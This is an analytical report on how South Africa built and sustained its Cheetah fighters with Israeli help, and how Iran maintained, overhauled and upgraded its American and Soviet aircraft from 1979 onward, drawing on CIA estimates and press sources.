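No version of the Cheetah fought in the Angolan war. The CIA said the air force kept them out because of their weak engine, though small numbers may also have mattered. The single-seat E entered service only in 1987 or 1988, and the air force kept at least two on alert day and night until the war ended in 1989, in case of an attack from the north. The CIA also judged in 1989, nearly six years after the rebuild began, that the Cheetah still did not perform as well as the F1, which South Africa had been unable to spare.

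According to Bayou Renaissance Man, the Cheetah's electronics and weapons could have matched those of the 1980s MiG-23, but its engine could not have given it the MiG's acceleration or top speed. This is typical of upgrades without a new engine. Adding electronics to an old airframe is often easier than adding power, because a much larger engine may need new intakes, a new rear fuselage and changes to the calculation of the aircraft's balance.

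South Africa later tested a Russian engine, the RD-33, on a two-seat Cheetah. The gain in performance was impressive, according to saairforce.co.za, but budget cuts and problems with the aircraft's centre of gravity ended the project. In 2001 Flight Daily News reported a Russian and South African plan to offer a similar upgrade, which would have kept Cheetahs flying for another 15 years. By then South Africa had ordered Swedish fighters.

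### Who did the work?

"This will always be our response to international boycotts and threats against us," Botha said at the unveiling, according to the book *Israeli Foreign Policy*. Officials described the Cheetah as a secret Armscor project. Thirty years later, Des Barker, a retired air force general, gave a similar account at an aerospace conference, crediting South African engineers and scientists with the expertise for a radical rebuild. Engineering News' report on his talk, *Jet fighter programmes stimulate South Africa's aerospace sector*, did not mention Israel.

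Some of this account is true. Atlas carried out most of the conversions in South Africa, and it needed less Israeli help as its staff gained experience, according to Bayou Renaissance Man. South African firms made the helmet sight and some of the missiles. Engineers there also adapted a new wing from the country's own fighter project, the Carver. In tests on a two-seat Cheetah, the wing improved the sustained rate of turn by 14 per cent and raised the maximum take-off weight by more than half a ton, but reduced top speed by about 5 per cent. The air force declined to buy the wing because it lacked the money, but the design is good evidence that South African engineers could by then do more than follow Israeli drawings.

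The case for Israeli involvement began with the Cheetah's resemblance to Israel's Kfir fighter. According to Mangasarian's *Independence or Dependence?*, a *Jane's Defence Weekly* correspondent who saw the new aircraft noted that its canards, wing notches and drooping nose matched those of the two-seat Kfir. The Cheetah lacked the Kfir's air scoop at the base of the tail, which indicated that it did not have the Kfir's American engine. In *Israel's Most Illicit Affair*, the journalist Glenn Frankel recounts asking Ezer Weizman, a former Israeli defence minister, about the likeness. Weizman smiled and replied, "I've noticed that as well," and Frankel reports no further admission.

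The Cheetah and the Kfir were both modified Mirage IIIs, so they would have looked alike in any case. But their matching canards, wing notches and noses are harder to attribute to coincidence, and the Cheetah's Israeli radar and display are harder still. According to Mangasarian, South African foreign ministry officials conceded in private that the Cheetah was a Kfir with some French and British electronics. That is somewhat overstated, since the Cheetah had a French engine and many South African parts. In 1989 the CIA, which had access to secret intelligence, called foreign assistance an important element of the programme.

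Bayou Renaissance Man reports that Israel converted the prototype, which the official accounts do not mention. He published a photograph that he says shows the half-painted aircraft in Israel with an Israeli air force marking. If he is right, Israeli engineers carried out the first and most difficult conversion, and Atlas then repeated it.

### The 1988 contract for the Cheetah C

The Cheetah C came from a separate deal with IAI, concluded in 1988 in breach of the UN embargo. Barrie, a journalist with *Flight International*, reported the deal after apartheid ended, when the South African air force still refused to name its partner. Israel had announced sanctions against South Africa in 1987 but said it would honour existing contracts. Israel presented the 1988 deal as one of these, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports. In 1991 the United States pressed Israel to stop its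 arms trade with South Africa but let this contract go ahead.

It is less certain what Israel delivered. DIMSE repeats a report that Israel sold South Africa 60 complete Kfirs that its air force no longer used, for $1.7 billion. Bayou Renaissance Man believes that Israel supplied the airframes for the 38 Cheetah Cs. He points out that some of South Africa's Mirage IIIs had crashed or worn out, that the first 16 had fuselages too short to convert, and that the Cheetah E had already absorbed many of the rest, which left too few suitable single-seaters for 38 more conversions. This is an inference, but the arithmetic is persuasive, and it would hold even if Israel sold fewer than 60 aircraft.

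Israel also seems to have supplied some airframes for the earlier versions. Airforce Technology reports that Atlas converted only 11 South African two-seaters to the D standard and that IAI provided five more Mirage and Kfir airframes, which would account for all 16 Ds.

In 2018 T. J. Huddlestone, a retired air force captain, denied that there was any record of Israel selling Kfirs to South Africa. In reply, *Arms sales documented* (BusinessLIVE, 2018) cited a mass of evidence that the two countries had developed the Cheetah together. Both claims could be true, because the sale of whole Kfirs is only reported, while the collaboration is well documented, including in Sasha Polakow-Suransky's book, which is based on more than 7,000 pages of records.

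When Botha unveiled the Cheetah in 1986, his defence minister, Magnus Malan, claimed that it would add new aircraft to the air force. Rebuilding old Mirages could not enlarge the fleet, but if Israel supplied the airframes for the Cheetah C, those imports eventually made Malan's claim true.

Israel may also have supplied experienced people. On 30 August 1987 its cabinet voted by 12 to 11 to cancel the Lavi, a fighter IAI was developing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company's president expected to lay off most of 4,000 employees, including 1,500 engineers assigned to the project. Some of them reportedly went to work for Atlas. They could have helped with the Cheetah C, but not with the design of the first Cheetahs, which were already flying.

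The Cheetah was therefore a joint project in which Israel supplied the model and most of the electronics, while Atlas did most of the labour and a growing share of the engineering. *Strategic Dependency and Isolation*, an article in the journal *Scientia Militaria*, likewise describes Israel as a source of both finished weapons and know-how for South African factories.

### What it cost

Published estimates put the Cheetah's cost in the billions of rand but are hard to compare. *Cheetahs fly through SA sky for the last time* (Gibson, 2008) gives about 3.5 billion rand for 60 aircraft, or 58 million rand each. The total is roughly $1.5 billion at the 1988 exchange rate of a little over two rand to the dollar. The reported price of the Israeli deal was $1.7 billion, also for 60 aircraft, so both figures may describe the same contract and leave out what South Africa spent at home.

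Bayou Renaissance Man estimates that each Cheetah cost well over twice as much as a new equivalent such as the French Mirage 2000. His estimate spreads research, tooling and production costs over all 71 aircraft, but he gives no total. The reported Israeli price alone works out to about $28 million per aircraft. At that price, his comparison would hold only if a new Mirage 2000 cost less than $14 million. Either the full programme cost much more than the Israeli contract or he overstates the difference.

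South Africa could not have bought a Mirage 2000 at any ordinary price, so a high premium does not by itself make the programme a mistake. The timing of the spending is harder to defend. South Africa signed the contract for the Cheetah C in 1988, the same year it accepted a regional peace settlement. It received the aircraft between 1993 and 1995, when the threat they were meant to counter had almost disappeared.

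### How well the Cheetah served

The best measures of a rebuilt fleet are its operational rate and accident rate. The histories on saairforce.co.za give neither, and there is little other evidence. Wikipedia's *2 Squadron SAAF* reports that the squadron flew its 28 Cheetahs for 1,050 hours in 2005, an average of 37.5 hours per aircraft. So little flying could mean that many aircraft were unfit to fly, but a shortage of money or pilots could also explain the low hours.

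On 1 April 2008 the air force flew 14 Cheetahs in a farewell formation, half the number the squadron had in 2005. The aircraft must have been carefully prepared for the event, so the flight does not show how many were ready on an ordinary day.

The Cheetah E had the shortest career. The air force withdrew all 16 in 1992, after four or five years, and disbanded their squadron. Most observers regard the E as a stopgap until the C arrived, and it served that purpose by guarding the north while the war lasted. But Atlas had renewed the airframes to fly for many more years, and most of that life went unused in storage. In 2003 Chile bought five to supply parts for its own similar fighters.

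The C lasted much longer, but in a shrinking air force. After apartheid ended, the new government prioritised social spending, and the air force kept only one squadron of 28 Cheetahs, a mixture of Cs and Ds. In 1983 the Mirage F1s had been too valuable to send to the factory. By 1997 the air force had retired the last of them, partly to put their engines into Cheetahs, according to Bayou Renaissance Man.

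Budget cuts also threatened the missile that would have made full use of the C's new radar. The radar could find aircraft at long range, but at first the C carried only short-range, heat-seeking missiles. Israeli companies were developing a longer-range, radar-guided missile with help from Kentron, a South African firm. Barrie reported that the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Cobus Toerien, told a conference in London that "a capability has been developed, but it may never be fielded". The air force also considered a Russian missile. It eventually got the missile Kentron had worked on, the R-Darter, which saairforce.co.za lists among the weapons the C carried in service.

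After the air force retired the Cheetah in April 2008, test pilots kept two Ds flying for trials of a new missile and used a third for spares, according to *Cheetah D's continue to fly!* (Wingrin, 2008). In December 2010 Ecuador agreed to buy 12 Cs, with five years of maintenance from Denel, Atlas's successor. Draken International, an American company that plays the enemy in air combat training, later bought another 12 Cheetahs.

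After these sales, foreign customers relied on South Africa for parts and repairs, as they would on an aircraft's original maker. South African industry had maintained the Cheetah for more than twenty years, but the air force was its only large customer. Denel says it had to re-establish its support for the aircraft, both in its own workshops and among local suppliers, soon after the air force retired it. Denel acquired test benches and ground equipment from Armscor in 2010 and later took control of an engine maintenance company.

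## How well did Iran maintain its American aircraft from 1979 to 1988?

Iran kept some of its American fighters flying through nearly eight years of war with Iraq, but their number fell steeply. US intelligence estimated that it had 233 operational fighters when the war began in September 1980, about 70 in July 1984 and at most 62 in June 1987. Combat probably explains more of that fall than the embargo does. The war began 19 months after the revolution, so the air force had to learn to work without American technicians while it was losing aircraft and crews to Iraq.

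### The repair industry the Shah left

By 1979, Iran had been building repair plants for about ten years. According to Razazzan's *The Iran helicopters*, it began in 1969 by setting up a company to support helicopters bought from the Italian firm Agusta. The company expanded after 1973 to support a large fleet from the American maker Bell. Iran Aircraft Industries, which ran the depot for fighters, followed in 1970 as a joint venture with Northrop, the maker of the F-5, according to the American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight*. A third state company, Iran Electronics Industries, handled military electronics. From the mid-1970s Iran also signed agreements to co-produce aircraft, helicopters, anti-aircraft missiles and computers, according to FAS's *Iran*, but it had only a few years to learn from them before the revolution.

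These plants relied heavily on foreigners, and the Shah's weapons as a whole required many thousands of American support staff, according to The National Interest's *How the Shah Entangled America*. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary in the mid-1970s, doubted that Iran could absorb what it was buying, and it reportedly had to import even truck drivers.

More than 40,000 American military advisers left after the revolution, according to *Iran's Air Forces* (Nadimi, 2005). The figure is so large that it probably includes civilian contractors. The US government banned further military sales to Iran in March 1979, eight months before President Carter stopped shipments of spare parts.

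The plants, their Iranian staff and a large stock of parts remained. After seeing Israel run short of supplies in the 1973 war, the Shah's air force had ordered enough extra parts and weapons to fight for many months without outside help, according to Cooper and Bishop's *I Persian Gulf War, 1980-1988* (2003). The new government used this stock sparingly. Iranian F-4s and F-5s were flying perhaps 10 to 20 per cent as much as before the revolution, partly for fear of exhausting the American parts, according to the CIA memorandum *Iran* (1980). The CIA's archive lists the memorandum under 1989, but its information dates from 1 May 1980.

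### The fleet in 1980 and 1984

The fullest public account of the fleet is the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (September 1984), a top secret paper that the agency later released. Its table compares the fighters Iran had at the start of the war with those it had in July 1984. The operational rates in brackets are calculated from the CIA's numbers.

| Fighter | Inventory, Sept 1980 | Operational, Sept 1980 | Wartime losses | Inventory, July 1984 | Operational, July 1984 |
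|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 195 | 98 (50%) | 100 | 80 | 35 (44%) |
| F-5 | 175 | 105 (60%) | 90 | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| F-14 | 76 | 30 (39%) | 6 | 70 | 15 (21%) |
| Total | 446 | 233 (52%) | 196 | 230 | 70 (30%) |

The fall from 52 to 30 per cent is less certain than it looks. Rather than counting the operational fighters of September 1980, the CIA assumed that 50 per cent of the F-4s, 60 per cent of the F-5s and 40 per cent of the F-14s were fit to use, so the 52 per cent is an average of three assumptions. The first two resemble the agency's view in May 1980 that about half of the F-4s and more than half of the F-5s were operational. At that time it thought Iran had only 135 F-5s, 40 fewer than in the later table.

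The CIA thought its figures for F-4 and F-5 losses and readiness were probably accurate to within 10 aircraft. An error of that size matters much more for the 20 operational F-5s than for the 100 lost F-4s. The true number of operational F-5s could have been anywhere from 10 to 30, which would put the operational rate between about 13 and 38 per cent.

The CIA's text gives a range of 65 to 80 operational fighters across all three types, or 28 to 35 per cent of the fleet. It says the number might be as high as 120, though many of those aircraft would have lacked the equipment or weapons for combat. A total of 120 would be 52 per cent of the fleet, the same rate the CIA assumed for 1980. The size of the decline therefore depends on whether aircraft that could fly but not fight are counted as operational.

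In October 1984 the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that Iran had about 95 combat aircraft left, including 35 F-4s and 50 F-5s, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The CIA counted 230, but it included aircraft that crews had stripped for parts, which the institute may have left out.

### How much of the decline came from combat?

By July 1984 Iran had lost 196 fighters in the war, and 160 of the 230 that remained were not operational. The CIA's text says about 150 were grounded by shortages of parts and other maintenance needs. Subtracting the losses from the original 446 leaves 250, not 230. Accidents and scrapping may account for the missing 20, or the estimates may be off by that much.

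On the CIA's assumptions, 213 fighters, nearly half the fleet, were already out of use in September 1980, more than in 1984. Any air force has some aircraft in repair, but this share is high, so much of the damage from the loss of American support had probably occurred before the war began.

If 52 per cent of the 230 remaining fighters had been operational in 1984, Iran would have had 120 operational fighters instead of 70. The number of operational fighters fell by 163 between the two dates, so the smaller fleet accounts for 113 of that drop and the lower operational rate accounts for the other 50.

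Even those 50 are weak evidence that maintenance got worse, because combat mostly removes aircraft that can fly. The CIA found no significant war damage at Iran's nine air bases, so Iran probably lost most of the 196 in the air. If all of them were operational when Iran lost them, the sum is:

- 233 operational in September 1980 − 196 lost = 37 left
- 70 operational in July 1984 − 37 left = 33 returned to use

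By this calculation, ground crews returned 33 more fighters to service than breakdowns and shortages took out of it, and all of that gain came from the F-4s. The gain disappears if 60 per cent of the fleet was operational in 1980. Even so, the drop in the operational rate is clearly not a simple measure of decay.

The F-5 shows how misleading the operational rate can be. It was the simplest of the three fighters to support, yet only a quarter of those left in 1984 were operational. F-5s flew more sorties than any other Iranian type, according to Cooper and Bishop, and Iran lost 90 of them. Many of the remaining 80 had probably been unfit to fly since before the war.

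### What failed first

Shortages ranged from tyres to advanced electronics. Tyres and seats were the easiest to replace, because governments controlled their export less strictly. According to the CIA, the most critical shortages were in avionics (the aircraft's electronics), engine components, flight controls and radar. The electronic warfare equipment on the F-4s was in such poor repair that air force headquarters ordered crews to remove it. The aircraft could still fly without it, but they were much easier for Iraqi missiles to hit.

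Many of the heat-seeking sensors in Iran's short-range Sidewinder missiles did not work properly, and technicians could not repair the guidance systems of the long-range Phoenix missiles. At Bandar Abbas, a base near the mouth of the Gulf, only six of the 13 aircraft carried their full load of four air-to-air missiles. Iran also lacked good weapons for attacking ships. On 10 June 1984, an F-4 dropped nine bombs on a tanker and missed with all of them, then fired rockets, one of which lightly damaged the deck.

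Iran's easiest source of parts was its own grounded fighters. By September 1984 crews had stripped most of the unusable aircraft and nearly exhausted their parts. Cannibalisation can leave an aircraft that needed one part needing fifty, so many of the 160 grounded fighters were probably beyond recovery unless Iran found a large new supply of parts.

About 120 foreign technicians did or supervised the difficult maintenance. They included Filipinos, Koreans and people from at least one West European country, who worked on F-4s and F-5s. The depot alone had employed some 650 foreigners in 1977. The lower number could mean that Iranians had taken over much of the work, or that much of it was no longer being done. The second explanation seems more likely, because the CIA reported little progress in maintenance.

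Depot work had slowed. Before the war, periodic maintenance of an F-4 at Iran Aircraft Industries took two or three months. By the end of 1983 it took four to six, according to the CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), and the number of F-4s waiting there had been growing since early 1982. F-5s rarely went to the plant. Iran had flown the F-5 longer than its other fighters, and crews at the air bases probably knew it well enough to maintain it themselves.

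Iran Aircraft Industries also tried to make engine parts for the F-4, with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians, but had had little success by 1984. The depot had reported in 1975 that it could repair every component of that engine, but this ability had not carried over to manufacturing.

### Purges, rivalry and sabotage

Iran's government also damaged the air force, which it distrusted. The service had been the Shah's favourite, and its officers had mostly trained in the United States. In May 1980 the CIA put the purge of pilots first among the causes of decline, followed by the cut in training, poor maintenance and the shortage of parts. The CIA later estimated that the government had removed more than a third of the Shah's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war, and that at least another third died in the first two years of fighting. Fewer than 150 remained in 1984.

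The government's distrust of air force personnel affected the workshops as well as the supply of pilots. When the war killed or wounded air force personnel, the government normally chose their replacements for religious commitment over professional skill. It kept some technicians in the service against their will because nobody else could do their jobs. The CIA also reported that interference by the Joint Military Staff had affected maintenance.

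Pilots and technicians had been at odds since before the revolution. The technicians resented the pilots' privileges and their own lack of promotion. According to the CIA, ground staff sabotaged fighters, which caused an F-5 to crash in mid-1982 and forced several F-14s to make emergency landings. Some pilots became so afraid of their aircraft that they looked for medical reasons to stop flying.

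The sabotage reports may be unreliable. Pilots complained of faulty engines, radars, landing gear and weapons, but an air force without spare parts would likely have the same faults. A pilot who distrusted his ground crew might well have mistaken a worn component for sabotage. Even if every reported case was real, there were too few to account for 160 grounded fighters.

Cooper and Bishop attribute the maintenance problems of 1984 mainly to operations so intense that crews could not keep to their normal schedules, and only secondarily to a lack of parts. They estimate that the air force flew at least 100 combat sorties a day during that year's ground offensive. With 70 operational fighters, each would have had to fly about 1.4 times a day, which is possible for a short period. But the CIA reported that the air force was saving its aircraft and had largely confined itself to defending Iranian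 territory. Cooper and Bishop also maintain that the F-14 fleet stayed fully operational throughout the war, which no CIA count supports. Their claim that Iran had large stocks of parts is more convincing, since the CIA itself saw the air force rationing them in 1980.

Iran's transport aircraft help to separate the embargo's effect from the other causes of grounded aircraft, because the same air force maintained them under the same government. Most of the transports still worked at the end of 1983, including 12 Boeing 747s and eight Boeing 707s. Iran could buy parts for both types by re-registering the aircraft as civilian. If purges and distrust had been the main reason aircraft were grounded, the transports should have suffered more than they did. The comparison is imperfect, since transports are simpler than fighters and saw much less combat. Even the Boeings had trouble with equipment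 that had no civilian use. In October 1984 the defence publisher Jane's reported that four 707 tankers had not flown for many weeks because of shortages and broken refuelling gear, according to Papers Past.

### The air force's own workshops

The air force responded by deciding to make its own spare parts. Its Industrial Research Unit led the work and was later renamed the Self-Sufficiency Jihad, with "jihad" meaning a collective effort. Teams of specialists formed links with universities and technical schools. According to Nadimi, by the last stages of the war the organisation had set up workshops at several air bases to do depot-level maintenance on worn and damaged equipment. Iran no longer depended on one central plant for all its heaviest repairs.

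The workshops also helped replace the missing technical data. When specialists took a system apart for repair, they measured its parts and drew up blueprints so that Iranian factories could copy the parts, though each copy still needed testing. China used very similar methods and later helped Iran set up production lines.

It is hard to say how much the workshops contributed during the war. According to FAS, Iran could make some aircraft parts by the mid-1980s. Razazzan writes that the helicopter company's experts became self-sufficient in maintenance after the revolution. But according to the CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1984), Iran was still getting parts for its CH-47 transport helicopters from Italy in the early 1980s.

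The March 1984 CIA study that reported the depot delays also estimated that 61 to 77 Iranian fighters were operational: 14–20 F-14s, 17–21 F-5s and 30–36 F-4s. Analysts based the estimate on imagery of airfields and repair plants up to 31 December 1983. This number had risen slightly in the second half of 1983, when they would have expected war losses and maintenance problems to reduce it.

The CIA was unsure why the count had risen slightly. It suggested that Iran had become better at stripping derelict aircraft for parts, or was flying more aircraft with some systems out of order. Several informants had reported such flights. The study's analysts had no information that parts had arrived from other countries, but another CIA paper two months later listed American aircraft parts from Israel among Iran's purchases. Any of these, or a counting error, could explain a small rise. The analysts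 assumed that fighters inside shelters were unusable because they saw no activity around them, so they may have missed some usable ones.

Later estimates give a rough picture of the whole war:

| Date | Operational fighters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 233 | Assumed rates for each type |
| April 1982 | About 100 | About 450 before the war, less 175 lost and 175 grounded |
| December 1983 | 61–77 | Imagery; "operational" means capable of flight |
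| July 1984 | 65–80 | Intelligence estimate of fully operational aircraft |
| August 1986 | Perhaps as few as 50 | Intelligence estimate |
| June 1987 | 50–62 | "Flyable, if not fully operational" |

The 1986 figure comes from the CIA's *Iran* (1986), and the 1987 figure comes from the CIA's *Iran and the Superpowers in the Gulf* (1987), a joint estimate by several US agencies. The estimates use different definitions. The two from 1984 may not be independent, since the September paper repeats several of the March study's counts of transport aircraft.

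Most of the decline came early in the war. Iran lost about 175 fighters in the first 19 months and only about 20 more in the next 27. The number of operational fighters fell by about 30 over those 27 months, so combat can account for most of the drop even after 1982. Maintenance seems to have roughly kept pace with wear in a small fleet that flew cautiously, but the workshops were only partly responsible for this stabilisation. Cooper and Bishop report secret deliveries of parts from the United States and Israel in 1985, increasing over the next two years. Even with this help, fewer fighters were flyable in 1987 than in 1984.

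### The forecast of collapse

In May 1980 the CIA expected the air force to decay much faster than it did. It thought that few if any F-14s would be airworthy after 1980, and that Iran's best pilots and aircraft would struggle to sustain intensive operations for more than a few days against any plausible enemy. It warned that by mid-1981 the air force might no longer be a credible defence against any air threat.

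The war tested this forecast within five months. Iraq bombed Iranian air bases on 22 September 1980, and the next morning Iran sent 140 fighters against Iraq, according to Cooper and Bishop. That number is plausible, since it is 60 per cent of the 233 fighters that the CIA later thought were operational. The large daily raids continued for almost a week, and the air force then attacked the invading army until late October. Defence specialists in London had also underestimated the air force. They believed that many F-14s were grounded for lack of parts or expert maintenance, according to Papers Past's *Iran forces crippled by embargo on spares*.

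Whether these operations changed the course of the war is a separate question, because an air force can fly far more than its enemies expected and still fail to destroy anything important. Dadpay and Azodi (2020), in *How the Iranian air force turned the tide*, credit the air force with a great deal, but the CIA held in its 1984 paper that it had never been a significant factor.

The F-14 forecast was the least accurate. The CIA still counted about 15 as operational in July 1984, three and a half years after it had expected nearly all of them to be unfit to fly. It had assumed that the F-14s would keep deteriorating at the same rate, although it admitted that it could not judge how many were working at the time. It had also based that rate on unusual months, when experienced officers were in prison and aircraft stood idle partly because the air force was saving parts. The invasion gave the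 government a reason to release the officers and use the parts.

The warning about air defence proved more accurate, although the clearest evidence dates from after mid-1981. By 1984 Iraqi aircraft were attacking ships in the northern Gulf almost without loss. That September the CIA judged that Iran would need at least three to five years to field an effective air force, even if it found a supplier of new fighters. In August 1986 the CIA reported that shortages of aircraft, parts and air defence equipment had prevented Iran from effectively defending its economic facilities against recent raids. Cooper and Bishop, however, think Iran's air defences improved in the last two years of the war.

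## What has Iran's defence industry learned to repair, upgrade and replace since 1988?

Since its war with Iraq ended in 1988, Iran has learned to overhaul several types of American- and Soviet-designed aircraft, though slowly and in small numbers. It has fitted some of them with new electronics and weapons, but outside analysts reject its claims to have built new fighters. The industry did best with missiles and drones, which Iran chose to develop instead of restoring its air force, and its products were tested in wars in 2025 and 2026.

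### Overhauls by small teams

Iranian officials sometimes announce how much labour an overhaul took. In April 2018 the air force said it had returned an F-4E to service after several years on the ground. The overhaul took 18 months and 18,000 hours of work, according to Arabian Aerospace's *Iran continues to return grounded jets to airworthy status*. A MiG-29, a Soviet fighter, flew again in August 2012 after 12 years out of use. Its overhaul took 24 months and 21,000 hours and included three new electronic systems, according to Defence Blog's *Iranian Air Force Overhauls C-130 Military Transport Plane*. At Shiraz, technicians spent about 35,000 hours on each of several Su-24 bombers, the first Su-24s they had overhauled, according to Tasnim's *Iranian Air Force Successfully Overhauls Sukhoi Warplane*.

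Someone who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks works 1,800 hours a year. At that rate, the announced hours convert as follows:

| Aircraft | Hours of labour | Working years | Duration | Average full-time team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 18,000 | 10 | 18 months | 6.7 people |
| MiG-29 | 21,000 | 11.7 | 24 months | 5.8 people |
| Su-24 (each) | 35,000 | 19.4 | Not announced | – |

Six or seven people is a small team for a twin-engined fighter. The hours may leave out work done in the workshops that overhauled the engines and made the parts, or the aircraft may have stood idle for months while the team waited for parts. The amount of labour needed does not by itself explain the slow pace, since 100 mechanics working at the F-4E's rate could finish ten aircraft a year. The hours also do not measure how much Iran depended on foreign parts. Arabian Aerospace reports that Iran returned old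 jets to service using both copied parts and parts acquired secretly abroad.

Aircraft also waited a long time for overhaul. An air force Chinook transport helicopter ran out of permitted flying hours in December 2010 but did not reach the overhaul plant until 2013, according to Shephard Media's *Overhauled Chinook delivered to Iranian Air Force*. Its return brought the air force's Chinook fleet to just seven. Officials publicise successes, so other overhauls may have gone worse.

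In August 2025 Iran's civil aviation chief, Hossein Pourfarzaneh, announced the country's first complete overhaul of the engine of a BK 117, a light helicopter. The overhaul followed several years of intensive work, according to Press TV's *Iranian technicians overhaul engine of BK 117 helicopter* (2025). The announcement came 46 years after the revolution and 50 years after Iran's depot reported that it could repair every component of the F-4's engine. Skill with one engine evidently does not transfer easily to another, because each has its own materials, tolerances and test procedures. Iran may also have had little reason to learn to overhaul this engine while foreign workshops would still do it.

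By 2005 the air force was losing skilled technicians to retirement and had pooled those who remained in central task forces, according to Nadimi. It had neglected to train a new generation in the early years after the revolution, and an air university founded after the war with Iraq only partly made up for that. Local overhauls did not stop the decline of the Bell 212 helicopter, the type in which President Ebrahim Raisi died in 2024. Fewer of them were airworthy as sanctions cut off parts, according to ABC News' *Iran helicopter crash shows Tehran's reliance on an aging fleet*.

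Iran's repair work achieved the most with the F-14. The CIA counted about 15 operational F-14s in July 1984, and recent estimates range from a handful to 25, according to TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes*. Crews may therefore have kept a similar number flying for four decades, including twenty years after the US Navy retired the type. They cannibalised other F-14s for parts, and some of the aircraft still flying had radars that no longer fully worked.

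### New fighters from old F-5s

Iran's best-known upgrades began with the F-5, the simplest of the Shah's American fighters. The United States had supplied 141 single-seat F-5Es and 28 two-seat F-5Fs, according to Jennings's *Iranian fighter capabilities*.

The first derivative, the Azarakhsh of the 1990s, relied heavily on the F-5's design but may have had more powerful engines and a stronger fuselage to take the extra stress. HESA, the state aircraft manufacturer, described it as entirely Iranian and ready for mass production but apparently built only five or six, according to The National Interest's *F-5 Rebrand*.

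The Saeqeh, which followed in the mid-2000s, had two tail fins instead of one to improve take-off and manoeuvring. Nadimi still classed it as a prototype in December 2005. It reportedly entered service in 2007, but Iran has not disclosed how many it built or published performance data that would show whether the new tail helped.

Iran unveiled the Kowsar jet in August 2018. It had no apparent external differences from an F-5F. The National Interest's *See This Picture?* reports that the aviation analyst Babak Taghvaee suggested it was an ordinary F-5F with new electronics, rumoured to be Chinese. Iran's defence ministry later announced the delivery of three Kowsars with a new multirole radar. Binnie's *Iran announces delivery of Kowsar jets, shows F-5Fs* reports that the ministry's own photographs appeared to show three F-5Fs, a type Iran had flown since before the revolution.

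Analysts accept that Iran modernised some F-5s. In Forbes' *Iran's 'New' Fighter Jet Provokes Derision* (2018), Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, agreed that the Kowsar was a modernised F-5. He said updating old airframes can achieve a lot "but this is pushing it". Iran's known output from the F-5 is also small, at eight or nine aircraft plus an undisclosed number of Saeqehs in more than 20 years. South Africa, with Israeli help, produced about 70 Cheetahs in about 12 years.

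Iran had more success with weapons for its old aircraft. By 2005 it was making a missile that closely resembled the American Sidewinder, several guided bombs, and an air-launched version of the Hawk, an American anti-aircraft missile. New weapons also have to work with the aircraft's radar and wiring. According to TWZ, Iran's efforts to give the F-14 new weapons had very mixed results.

### The Cobra helicopters

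Iran bought 202 AH-1J Cobra attack helicopters before the revolution, 62 of which could fire anti-tank missiles. It later ran at least two programmes to upgrade its Cobras. In January 2013 it showed the Toufan II, a Cobra with a sensor turret that follows the wearer's helmet sight, according to AIN's *Iran Shows New Attack Helicopter and Missiles* (2013). The defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, claimed that it had 11 new Iranian technologies, and the listed equipment included a laser system, new displays and digital rocket controls, according to Army Technology's *Iranian Army receives Toufan II attack helicopters*.

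Vahidi spoke of mass production, but the known numbers are small. The army had received ten of an earlier version, the Toufan I. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force the new government set up alongside the regular one, had nine Cobras. HESA had modernised only three of these, according to Taghvaee in *Iran's recently upgraded AH-1J Cobra fleet*.

Outside accounts differ on whether the Toufans are new helicopters. AIN calls the Toufan II a reverse-engineered Cobra, and Army Technology reports that observers widely consider the Toufan I a production copy. TWZ's *Evidence Of Mi-28 Havoc Attack Helicopters Delivered To Iran Grows* treats the whole family as American-made helicopters with Iranian improvements. TWZ's reading is more convincing, because Iran had inherited enough Cobras to upgrade old airframes instead of building new ones.

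The upgrades did not solve the problem of keeping the helicopters in service. In May 2025 the commander of army aviation claimed that the range of its helicopter missiles had increased more than sevenfold and that Iran made every component (Iran International, *Iran says army helicopter missile systems upgraded*, 2025). By January 2026 evidence was growing that Russia had delivered Mi-28 attack helicopters to Iran. TWZ noted that the Cobras were becoming harder to sustain and that the Mi-28 could survive more damage and carry more weapons than the Cobra.

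### Why Iran chose missiles and drones

Iran had little chance of buying a modern air force. Under American pressure, Russia refused to sell Iran new combat aircraft beyond those already ordered by the early 1990s, and China offered designs that Nadimi calls "semi-obsolescent". Reports in 2013 of a contract for 250 Russian Su-30 fighters came to nothing. From 2010 to 2020 a UN resolution banned sales to Iran of combat aircraft, attack helicopters and other major weapons, along with spare parts and related technical help, according to the American Iranian Council.

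Nadimi reports that Iran's commanders knew even a larger air force would probably have lost to the United States. They looked for ways to hurt a stronger enemy with weapons that didn't require control of the air, including ballistic missiles, attack drones, sea mines and small fast boats.

Missiles also don't require much of the work that Iran's fighter workshops had failed at. A fighter needs support for decades, while a missile's owner only has to keep it in working order until its single flight, which usually lasts minutes. A missile also doesn't need a pilot with years of training. This gives a state that is bad at long-term support good reason to prefer missiles.

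Politics had the same effect. The government distrusted the regular forces it had inherited from the Shah and favoured the IRGC, which controls most of the missiles. By 2005 the IRGC's air arm was relatively well funded and recruited the best technical graduates. The economist Ali Dadpay wrote for the Stimson Center during the 2026 war that the regular air force and navy received half as much money as the IRGC.

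Iran's early ballistic missiles were based on foreign designs, the Shahab-1 and Shahab-2 on Soviet missiles and the Shahab-3 on a North Korean one. Iranian engineers turned the Shahab-3 into the simpler and more reliable Ghadr-1, and then into the Emad in 2015. The later Sejil-2 appears to be an original design that Iran can mostly make itself. The American Iranian Council credits this progress to help and imports from Russia, China and above all North Korea. Iran moved from foreign missiles to its own in about three decades, but it never completed the same shift with fighters.

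The drones likewise combined Iranian research with copies of foreign drones and imported parts. *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a leaked Russian assessment from November 2022 that Iran could make about 5,000 engines and 500 airframes a year for the Shahed-136 attack drone. Those figures differ tenfold, so either airframes limited production or one of the figures is wrong. CSIS adds that production depended on a steady supply of foreign components, including electronics and engines. For its missiles, Iran imported propellant chemicals, carbon fibre, sensors and machine tools, according to US sanctions notices and court records examined in *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026).

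### What the 70 and 90 per cent count

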